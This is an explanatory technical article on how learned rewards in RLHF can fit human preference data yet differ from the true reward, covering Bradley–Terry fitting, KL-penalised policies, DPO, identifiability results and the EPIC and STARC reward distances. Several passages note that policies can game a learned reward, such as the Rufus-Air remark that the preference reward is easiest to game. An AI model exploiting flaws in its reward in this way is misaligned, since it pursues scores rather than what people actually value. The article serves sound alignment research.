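# How far a learned reward can differ from the true reward when both explain the same human preference data

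## Background: how a reward is learned from pairwise choices

A reward function gives a number to each output an AI system might produce, and training pushes the system towards outputs with high numbers. For many tasks, such as writing helpful replies, nobody can write such a function down, but most people can read two replies and say which they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices, fit a reward function that predicts them, and train the system to score well on it. This fitted function is the learned reward. The true reward is a hypothetical function that scores outputs exactly as the person choosing values them, and nobody observes it. The two can differ a good deal while predicting the same choices, which matters because developers train the system on the learned reward.

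Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward.

By 2026 learned rewards are used for a narrower range of tasks. Where a program can check the answer to a sum or run the tests on a piece of code, developers train on the result of the check, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reserves learned reward models for tasks with no such check. Rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one, are an alternative even for those tasks, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks. Chang, Cheng and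 colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon in which RLHF comes last. They consider the preference reward the easiest to game, and putting it last gives the model less time to do so. That one stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%.

### From choices to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the steps with one prompt from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Answer A, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. Answer C, from the older model Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The person judging them preferred A. Answer B, placed between them, is invented and gives only Ramaphosa's name.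 The numbers below are also invented.

The answers usually come from a model that has already learned to imitate good written replies. A person then sees two of them at a time and picks one. People disagree with each other, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so the quantity to model is a choice probability: the chance that a person prefers one given output to another. Nearly all of this work assumes that the choice probability depends only on the reward gap, the difference in reward between the two outputs, and in one particular way:

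$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 with taste tests in mind. In one of their examples, which Bradley revisits in *Paired Comparisons* (1982), two judges compare roast pork from hogs on different diets. Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the same formula for chess players in the 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023).

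When two outputs have the same reward, each is equally likely to win. With a reward gap of 1, the better one wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95% of the time. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the better output's odds of winning by e, about 2.7. If the true rewards of outputs A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, people should prefer A to B in 73 comparisons out of 100, B to C in 88, and A to C in 95.

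The first two of these figures are enough to predict the third, even if nobody has compared A with C. The odds of A against B are about 2.7 to 1 and those of B against C about 7.4 to 1. Multiplying them gives the odds of A against C, about 20 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues also show the converse, that if odds always multiply in this way, the Bradley–Terry formula must hold. This is a strong condition on human taste, and whether people meet it has to be tested.

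Fitting now means searching for the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. The usual yardstick is the log loss, the average negative log probability that the fitted model gives to the choices people made:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)\big)$$

If the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen over B, that comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. A model that gives each option a 50% chance in every comparison has a log loss of 0.69. With 100 comparisons of each pair, split as above, rewards of 3, 2 and 0 reduce the loss to about 0.38. No reward can reduce it much further, because 27 out of 100 people chose B over A. A log loss well above zero therefore doesn't indicate a bad fit, and reaching the lowest possible loss means only that the reward gets the choice probabilities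 right.

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It passes a weighted sum of inputs through the sigmoid to get a probability, and uses the weights that give the lowest log loss. Here the outcome is whether the person picked the first response. Liu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, so the reward gap is the same weights applied to the difference between the two responses' features. Those differences are the inputs to the regression, and any feature with the same value for both responses cancels out.

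In a large language model, the features are the network's internal representation of the text, which is 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B. Developers take a pretrained model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. Training then changes the features as well as the weights, but the loss function is the same. The network also scores any text it is given, including texts unlike any that people compared.

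### From a reward to a policy

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its outputs. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to each prompt. Developers look for a policy that has a high average learned reward but stays close to a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. Without that constraint, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response to each prompt, and if the learned reward has a flaw, that response may well score highest because of the flaw.

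The measure of distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For each response, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the new policy than under the old, then average over the responses the new policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

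for each prompt, averaged over prompts, where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety.

The solution has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can gain nothing, so the reward minus β times the log of the probability ratio must be the same for every response. Rearranged, that gives

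$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is the old one with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. No one can list every possible reply, so in practice a reinforcement learning algorithm approaches this solution by sampling replies, scoring them and adjusting the model a little at a time.

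To work through the formula with three answers, suppose the reference policy gives A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and the learned reward equals the true one. Regret is the true reward lost by using a given policy instead of the best one. Here, the best policy always answers A and earns a reward of 3.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward | Regret | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
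| Reference | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 24% | 32% | 44% | 1.36 | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 2.45 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.25 | 97% | 3% | under 0.01% | 2.97 | 0.03 | 1.48 |

A lower β is therefore better when the learned reward is correct, but it also makes the exponential amplify any errors more. If the learned reward overstates the gap between A and B by half a unit, the odds of A against B in the final policy are too high by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.25. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about errors that look minor during reward fitting.

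Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula for the reward. A response's reward equals β times the log of its probability ratio, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and so cancels out of the reward gap. Substituting this expression into the log loss lets developers fit the policy directly to people's choices without a separate reward model, although the policy still implicitly defines a reward.

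### Three reasons a reward can fit and still be wrong

A learned reward can be far from the true reward even if it predicts choices as well as any function could. This can happen for three separate reasons, which require different remedies.

Exact ambiguity arises when two rewards imply identical choice probabilities for every pair that people compare, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C changes no gap, and the 5 cancels out of the policy. But if people compared only A with B, even a million times, the data would determine the gap between those two very precisely and give no information about C. Learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C would then have exactly the same log loss as learned rewards of 3, 2 and 4. At β = 0.25, the first set gives the good policy in the last row of the table,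 while the second gives a policy that answers "Jacob Zuma" more than 99% of the time and has a regret of 2.98 out of a possible 3.

A real network would score C by extrapolating from other responses, and the score might be sensible, but no comparison would have tested it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a less artificial example, in which a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. We cannot tell from that choice how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity. If the more cautious answer is also the longer one in every pair, a reward for length alone may fit the data as well as a reward for caution. More pairs of the same kind would not help distinguish the two rewards. That would require different pairs, such as long careless answers against short careful ones.

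In near ambiguity, the two rewards imply different choices, but the difference is too small to detect with any realistic amount of data. The sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, so all large reward gaps give nearly the same choice probabilities. For example, if two good answers have true rewards 10 and 12 points above that of a bad one, the first beats the bad answer 99.995% of the time and the second 99.9994%. In 10,000 comparisons of each with the bad answer, most likely neither would lose even once, and seeing the better one lose ten times would take about 1.6 million comparisons. Yet people would prefer the better answer to the other good one 88% of the time if they compared the two directly.

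In *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that, because of this flatness, the number of comparisons needed under earlier guarantees grew exponentially with the range of the reward. They expect this to be a problem for questions with one correct answer, where a right response beats a wrong one nearly every time. Their algorithm avoids the exponential growth by comparing new responses with progressively better ones. So near ambiguity depends partly on which pairs people see, and choosing better pairs can reduce it when collecting more comparisons cannot.

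Misspecification is a mismatch between how people choose and how the learning method assumes they choose. For example, raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater picks at random. If people do behave this way, the better output never wins more than 95% of the time. A plain Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair would then estimate a true reward gap of 3 as 2.3 and a true gap of 10 as 2.9. Both estimates would match the observed choice rates, even though the seven-unit difference between the gaps had shrunk to less than one. More data would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Correcting them requires a better model of how people choose, which can't be learned from the choice rate for one pair because some gap will reproduce any rate.

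## Working out which rewards the choices cannot separate

Exact ambiguity is easiest to study without near ambiguity and misspecification, so suppose that people make unlimited comparisons and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A reward is identifiable if no other reward fits these data, perhaps apart from changes that make no difference. What people compare determines how much ambiguity remains, and whether that ambiguity matters depends on how developers later use the reward.

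### Shifts and scale for single responses

Unlimited data give the exact choice probability P for every pair that people compare. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward gap then gives

$$r(y) - r(y') = \log\frac{P(y \text{ over } y')}{1 - P(y \text{ over } y')}$$

If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.731/0.269), or about 1. No other gap produces that percentage, so two reward functions that predict the same choices must have the same gap between any two responses that were compared. If a chain of comparisons connects C to every other response, adding the gaps along the chain gives each response's reward relative to C's. The two reward functions can then differ only by a constant added to every reward.

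People normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own c. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same choice probabilities and the same best policy under the KL penalty, since dividing by Z cancels the constant. DPO automatically selects the reward in each equivalent set for which Z is 1. With β = 1, it turns the rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C into 1.09, 0.09 and −1.91.

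These shifts cause problems when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer might decide to show users only replies that score above 1, or conclude from average scores that a model is better at poems than at medical questions. Neither is justified, because the human comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Comparing two policies on the same prompts is fine, since the constants cancel. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt makes the training updates less noisy without changing the best policy.

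The proof also assumed that a gap of 1 always means 73%. A more general version of the model divides the gap by a temperature T, which measures how erratic people are:

$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y')}{T}\right)$$

If T is unknown, the data determine only the ratio of the gap to T. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 with T = 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 6, 4 and 0 with T = 2. Setting T to 1, as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model does, amounts to choosing a unit for the reward.

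The unit affects a policy with a KL penalty, even though it doesn't change which response scores highest, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example, the policy at β = 1 gave answer A 60% of the time. With doubled rewards it would give A 83% of the time. Developers who try several values of β will correct for this without noticing, but they can't do so if T varies from prompt to prompt. If people are consistent about arithmetic and erratic about poetry, a fit that assumes T = 1 everywhere will make the gaps for arithmetic too large relative to those for poetry, and no single β can correct both.

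*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the reward for each response as a bell curve with its own average and spread (standard deviation). Choices between pairs cannot determine both, since doubling every average and every spread leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore adds judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds. For example, if a response clears a threshold of 0 in 84% of judgements and a threshold of 1 in 50%, its average must be 1. Its spread must also be 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its average. In a simulation, this method recovered both quantities, while methods using only pairwise choices did not.

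### Different steps, same total

The learned reward can differ from the true reward in more ways when people judge sequences of actions, such as a robot's routes. The reward function then scores each step, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount γ (here 0.9) once for every earlier step, so later steps count for less. If people choose between sequences according to their returns, quite different step rewards can lead to the same choices.

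Take a robot that begins at Start and has to get to Goal, where the run ends. It can go straight there or pass through Halfway. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each state, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential must be zero in any state where a run ends. Let it be 2 at Start and 5 at Halfway.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
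|---|---|---|
| Start to Halfway | 0 | 2.5 |
| Halfway to Goal | 10 | 5 |
| Start to Goal | 6 | 4 |
| Return via Halfway | 9 | 7 |
| Return going straight | 6 | 4 |

The shaped reward gives the robot 2.5 for reaching Halfway, while the true reward gives it nothing for that step. Both returns fall by exactly 2, the potential of Start, so the gap between the routes is still 3. Reaching Halfway adds 0.9 × 5 to the return, and leaving it subtracts 0.9 × 5. In a longer run, every potential except that of the starting state cancels in the same way.

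Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is the one-step case of potential shaping. The prompt is the starting state, the response is the action, and the episode then ends, so shaping can only subtract a constant for that prompt.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards several kinds of data cannot separate when the number of states and actions is finite. A trajectory is a complete run, and a fragment is any stretch of one. The table gives their results for four kinds of data, assuming the temperature is known. In every row, rewards for steps that can never happen can also take any value without changing the data.

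| What people provide | Rewards that still fit |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between fragments of any length | The true reward only |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | The true reward with any shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over trajectories | The same, and any positive multiple |
| Error-free rankings of fragments | At least every positive multiple; in some environments, any reward that keeps the order of the steps and leaves zero at zero |

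The result for fragments looks strong, but it depends on comparing a single step with an empty fragment, which has no steps and therefore a return of 0. The choice probability then depends only on the reward of the step, so the formula for the gap yields the reward itself. Real studies, including that of Christiano and colleagues, don't ask people whether they would prefer a video clip to nothing.

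Skalse and colleagues leave limits on fragment length to future work, but a simple case shows that these limits matter. Suppose people compare only single steps on the way to Goal. Subtracting 4 from every step's reward doesn't change the differences between steps, so rewards of −4, 6 and 2 for the three steps fit the comparisons as well as the true 0, 10 and 6. But the route via Halfway now has a return of −4 + 0.9 × 6 = 1.4, and going straight has a return of 2. Going straight has become the best route because the subtraction applies at every step and the route via Halfway has more steps. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would lower every policy's return equally, so the best policy would stay the same.

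For whole trajectories, comparing each run with one reference run determines all the returns up to a single constant. Two rewards whose returns differ by the same constant on every run can differ only by shaping. Under either reward, all runs that begin with the same path to a state earn the same rewards along that path. The two rewards' totals for the rest of the run must therefore differ by the same amount, whatever the robot does next. That amount depends only on the state, and it serves as the potential.

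The same reasoning applies to a language model, which writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People compare complete responses, so their choices can't show how much reward each token contributed. Any division of the reward among the tokens fits the choices equally well, provided each response's total stays the same, apart from a constant added to the total of every response to the same prompt.

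### Why mistakes are informative

People who never make mistakes reveal less about the reward than people whose mistakes become rarer, in a known way, as the difference in return grows. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the standard logistic model implies that A's return is higher by 1. If they always choose A without error, the difference could be 1 or 100. Error-free choices reveal only the order of the returns, although that order can sometimes narrow down the reward considerably.

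Skalse and colleagues construct two environments to show how much this varies. In one, a robot has two actions that leave it where it is, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Doing the first action twice is worth exactly as much as doing the second once, so people would rank the two as equal, and that tie determines the ratio between the rewards. In the other environment, one rewarded step leads to a state where nothing further happens, and the ranking shows only that the step is worth more than zero. For rankings of whole trajectories, they establish that shaping the reward or multiplying it by a positive constant never changes the ranking, but they don't establish exactly which other changes also preserve it.

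Choices involving gambles reveal the size of the gaps between rewards even if the person never makes mistakes. A person might choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the gamble is worth 3p on average, so the person is indifferent when p is two thirds. This places B two thirds of the way from C to A. Only the reward's zero point and unit remain undetermined, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed for preferences between gambles in general.

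Noisy choices can reveal the sizes of reward gaps, as choices between lotteries do, only if the mistake rate depends on the gap in a way the developer knows. If raters pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, however large the gap, the better option would win 90% of the time in every pair, and unlimited data would reveal only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues say that their results for noisy choices rely very heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't have this property.

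Even if people make fewer mistakes as the reward gap grows, the inferred size of the gap depends on the exact curve relating the two. Suppose people choose the better option 99.33% of the time in one pair and 99.995% in another. Under the logistic curve, the second gap is about twice the first (10 against 5), but if people's errors follow a bell curve, it is only about 1.6 times the first. The ratio between two fitted gaps therefore depends partly on the data and partly on the assumed curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong curve can bias the reward, and develops methods that learn a policy without assuming a particular curve.

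### Whether the ambiguity matters

A reward doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Skalse and colleagues propose a test: all the rewards that fit the data must give the same answer in the intended use. Write f(R) for the data that a reward R would generate and g(R) for whatever the developer wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

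for every pair of rewards. The same data can pass for one use and fail for another. Choices between responses to the same prompt pass if the aim is to find the best response to each prompt, and fail if the aim is to compare scores across prompts.

A learned reward is most often used to find the best policy in the environment where people made their comparisons. Noisy choices between whole trajectories give enough information for this. Shaping lowers every return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best, and rewards for steps that cannot happen don't affect any return. Noisy choices between fragments of any length are also enough, as are preferences between lotteries, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change how policies rank.

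Error-free rankings are enough to identify the best policy if every action has a certain outcome, because the best policy then produces the top-ranked run. They may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action always leads to B, while a risky one leads to A or C with equal probability. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, the safe action is worth 2 and the risky one 1.5. Rewards of 10, 2 and 0 rank the outcomes the same way but make the risky action worth 5. A system trained on those rewards would always choose the risky action and lose an average of 0.5 in true reward each time. Collecting more rankings of the three outcomes would not reveal the error, because both sets of rewards predict the same rankings.

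A KL penalty makes the test stricter. Preferences between lotteries do not determine the unit of reward, which is harmless when the developer wants the policy with the highest return. But if the developer has fixed β in advance, different units give different policies, as the doubled rewards for A, B and C did. The developer then has to choose the unit, either by assuming a noise level or by tuning β against an outside measure of quality.

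### Moving to a new environment

A reward can pass this test and still fail once the environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case. A person prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns a reward that ranks A first but C above B. While A is available, the system chooses it, and its behaviour looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the system chooses C, the worst of the three. Comparing B with C would have revealed this error, which could not be seen by watching the system choose A.

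Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result about changes in dynamics, the probabilities that an action leads to each possible next state. Suppose a robot can walk across a frozen river or take a bridge. In winter, walking across the ice gets it to the far bank 90% of the time and into the water 10%. The true rewards are 10 for the bank and −50 for the water, so walking across the ice is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The bridge is worth 2, so the ice is better.

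Now suppose that we can learn only the average value of each action from the data. Rewards of −20 for the bank and 220 for the water also average 4, so they fit the data equally well. In spring the ice is thinner, and the robot falls in on half of its crossings. Crossing then averages −20 under the true reward and 100 under the alternative, so a robot trained on the alternative would keep walking onto the ice.

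We could have chosen any number instead of 100. The winter average puts one condition on the two unknown rewards, and the value we choose for the spring average adds a second. Some pair of rewards always satisfies both conditions, because the winter and spring probabilities differ. This is a small example of the proof of their Theorem 4.2, which shows that for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and for any expected value we choose, some reward fits the old data and gives that value in the new environment.

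The theorem applies to data that depend on the reward only through its average over next states. Demonstrations are the main example, because an expert decides whether to cross before knowing how it will turn out. However many of one expert's choices we observe, they also determine the reward at best up to a potential for each state. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published this result in 2002, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates it.

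Comparisons of complete runs provide more information, because people can see whether the robot reached the bank or fell in, and their choices give separate information about the two outcomes. (With a gap as large as 60, a finite sample would show which is better but not by how much.) If the new environment only changes how often familiar steps occur, unlimited noisy comparisons of runs are still enough to find the best policy, since potential shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics. These comparisons provide no information about steps that were impossible before and are now possible. They also lose their advantage if people judge the decision to cross without seeing how it turned out, because people can then respond only to the average.

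The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, crossing has a reward of 4 in both winter and spring, and no reward can be redistributed between bank and water. But this restriction removes the ambiguity by assumption. The person in the example cares where the robot ends up, so a reward of 4 would be wrong in spring. Skalse and colleagues say the restriction may or may not be warranted, depending on whether the true reward ignores the next state.

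Data from a second environment are a better remedy. If demonstrations in spring show that crossing is worth −20 there, the two averages together give 10 for the bank and −50 for the water. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit Haoyang Cao and colleagues with showing that several environments can reduce ambiguity this way. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always narrows the possibilities if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They add that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so a new environment may help more than a new kind of question.

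### Measuring distance without counting harmless differences

Because so many differences between rewards are harmless, subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to measure how far apart they are. In the example with Start, Halfway and Goal, the shaped reward differs from the true one by 2.5, −5 and −2 on the three steps, a straight-line distance of 5.9. The reward with 4 subtracted from every step has a distance of 6.9. These distances are similar, but the shaped reward is as good as the true one, while subtracting 4 from every step reverses the robot's choice.

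Another approach is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how well it does. Gleave and colleagues object that a bad result may be the fault of the training, and a good one may not survive a change of environment. They propose EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the rewards directly. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

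where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the evaluator chooses. The potential of s lowers the reward of a step out of s, but it lowers the average reward of steps out of s equally, so subtracting that average cancels it. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps and reports the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiple, and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy for one reward, measured by the other, is at most

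$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

K measures how much more often the policies take a step than the chosen collection includes that step, and ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the reward used to measure regret. With γ = 0.9, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 160, so the guarantee is useful only when the distance is very small.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances between rewards, tied to a particular environment. It builds on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, a positive multiple and redistribution among next states that leaves the averages unchanged. A STARC distance removes these three differences by bringing each reward into a standard form and dividing the result by its size, then measures how far apart the results are.

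One way to reach the standard form is to pick any fixed policy, work out the value V of each state, meaning the average return from there on under that policy, and replace the reward of each step by the average over next states of

$$R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')$$

Suppose the robot's fixed policy chooses between the two routes with equal probability. Under the true reward, Halfway has a value of 10, and Start has a value of 7.5, the average of 9 and 6. The reward for going to Halfway therefore becomes 0 − 7.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 1.5. The other entries follow in the same way.

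| | True reward | Shaped reward | 4 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Halfway | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Value of Start | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Start to Halfway, standard form | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Start to Goal, standard form | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| Halfway to Goal, standard form | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true and shaped rewards now match exactly, so their distance is 0. Dividing each reward by its size turns the true reward into 0.71, −0.71 and 0, and the reward with 4 subtracted into −0.71, 0.71 and 0. The distance between those two is 2, the largest possible. This problem has only one decision, so two rewards that distinguish between the options must either match or be opposites. Larger problems also give distances between 0 and 2.

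The link to regret works in both directions. Write J for the average return of a policy under the true reward and d for the distance between the true and learned rewards. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then moving from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

for some constant U. There is also a smaller constant L such that, for some pair of policies which the learned reward ranks in this way, the loss is at least L times the same product. So a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The constants depend on the environment and on the version of the distance, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't translate into any particular percentage of lost reward.

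EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can have one in every environment, because when actions have no effect, all policies do equally well and regret is zero whatever the rewards. STARC has a lower bound because it takes the environment into account and treats all rewards as equal when actions have no effect. However, the bound holds only for the environment used in the calculation. With the winter probabilities, STARC puts the absurd reward of 220 for falling into the water at distance zero from the true one. EPIC would give a distance above zero because it ignores the dynamics. An evaluator who knows where the system will operate should therefore use STARC with the probabilities that apply there. EPIC makes more sense when those probabilities are unknown.

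In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Distances estimated from samples were much rougher. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, although the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. Other rewards fell in between in a sensible order, so the estimates were good enough to rank rewards but not to confirm that one was correct.

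Both methods become harder to use as environments grow. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable steps from one cell to another, while a robot that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages also need rewards for the steps the robot cannot take. STARC needs the value of each state, and estimating that can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. Their paper, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, proposes a variant of EPIC with additional averages, which works better when only a few of the steps appear in the data.

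Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, which is available in a benchmark but not for human preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human judgements and measuring other rewards against that. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true one is at most 0.1 more than its distance from the stand-in. They also suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, on the grounds that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if all the rewards were learned from the same comparisons, because none of them had data on what those comparisons left undetermined, and similar networks may well make the same mistakes there.

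## Converting errors in predicted choices into errors in reward

Unlimited comparisons would give the choice probabilities exactly, but a real dataset gives only estimates. The effect of an error on the inferred reward gap depends mostly on how lopsided the comparison is. An error of one percentage point hardly changes the gap when the comparison is close, but it can change the gap by several units when one option is almost always chosen.

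### Dividing by the slope

Where the choice probability is p, the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so a small change in the reward gap changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Inferring the reward from choices reverses this, so we divide by the slope:

$$\text{error in reward gap} \approx \frac{\text{error in choice probability}}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p(1-p)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

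where z is the reward gap. Once the gap is large, each extra unit multiplies this factor by about e. If the best output's reward exceeds the worst's by R, no gap is larger than R, and the worst factor is roughly exp(R).

| Reward gap | Choice probability | Factor 1/(p(1 − p)) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
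| 8 | 99.966% | 2,983 | 12,000 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 162,757 | 650,000 |

The last column assumes that people judge the same pair n times. The observed win rate then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by the sigmoid's slope gives a standard error of 1/√(n p(1 − p)) for the gap. As the win rate approaches 100%, its standard error shrinks, but the slope shrinks faster, so the standard error of the gap grows.

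The approximation holds only for small errors. With a true gap of 8, underestimating the choice probability by 0.034 percentage points lowers the gap to 7.3. Overestimating it by the same amount gives a probability of 100%, which no finite gap can produce. An exact version therefore has to limit the learned gap as well as the true one. If both lie between −R and R, then

$$|\text{learned gap} - \text{true gap}| \;\le\; (2 + e^{R} + e^{-R})\,|\hat p - p|$$

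where p̂ is the predicted choice probability. In the other direction there is no such problem. The slope is never more than 1/4, so an error of 0.1 in the gap changes the choice probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. A reward with accurate gaps always predicts choices well, but a reward that predicts choices well can have inaccurate gaps.

Suppose a good answer has a true reward 8 above that of a bad answer, and a learned reward puts it 12 above. The choice probabilities are 0.99966 and 0.99999. The KL divergence measures how easily comparisons can tell these apart, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes it out for a single pair:

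$$\mathrm{KL} = p\log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

Each comparison shifts the log odds between the true reward gap and the wrong one by about 0.001 nats on average, in favour of the true gap. It therefore takes about 1,000 comparisons of this one pair to favour the true gap by a factor of e, and about 3,000 to favour it by 20 to 1. Each choice of the bad answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true gap by 55, while each choice of the good answer lowers them by 0.03%. In 1,000 comparisons there is a 72% chance that nobody chooses the bad answer, in which case the data slightly favour the wrong gap.

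An equally large error is easy to detect when two answers are close in quality. If they are equally good but the learned reward scores one 4 higher than the other, each comparison provides about 1,300 times as much information.

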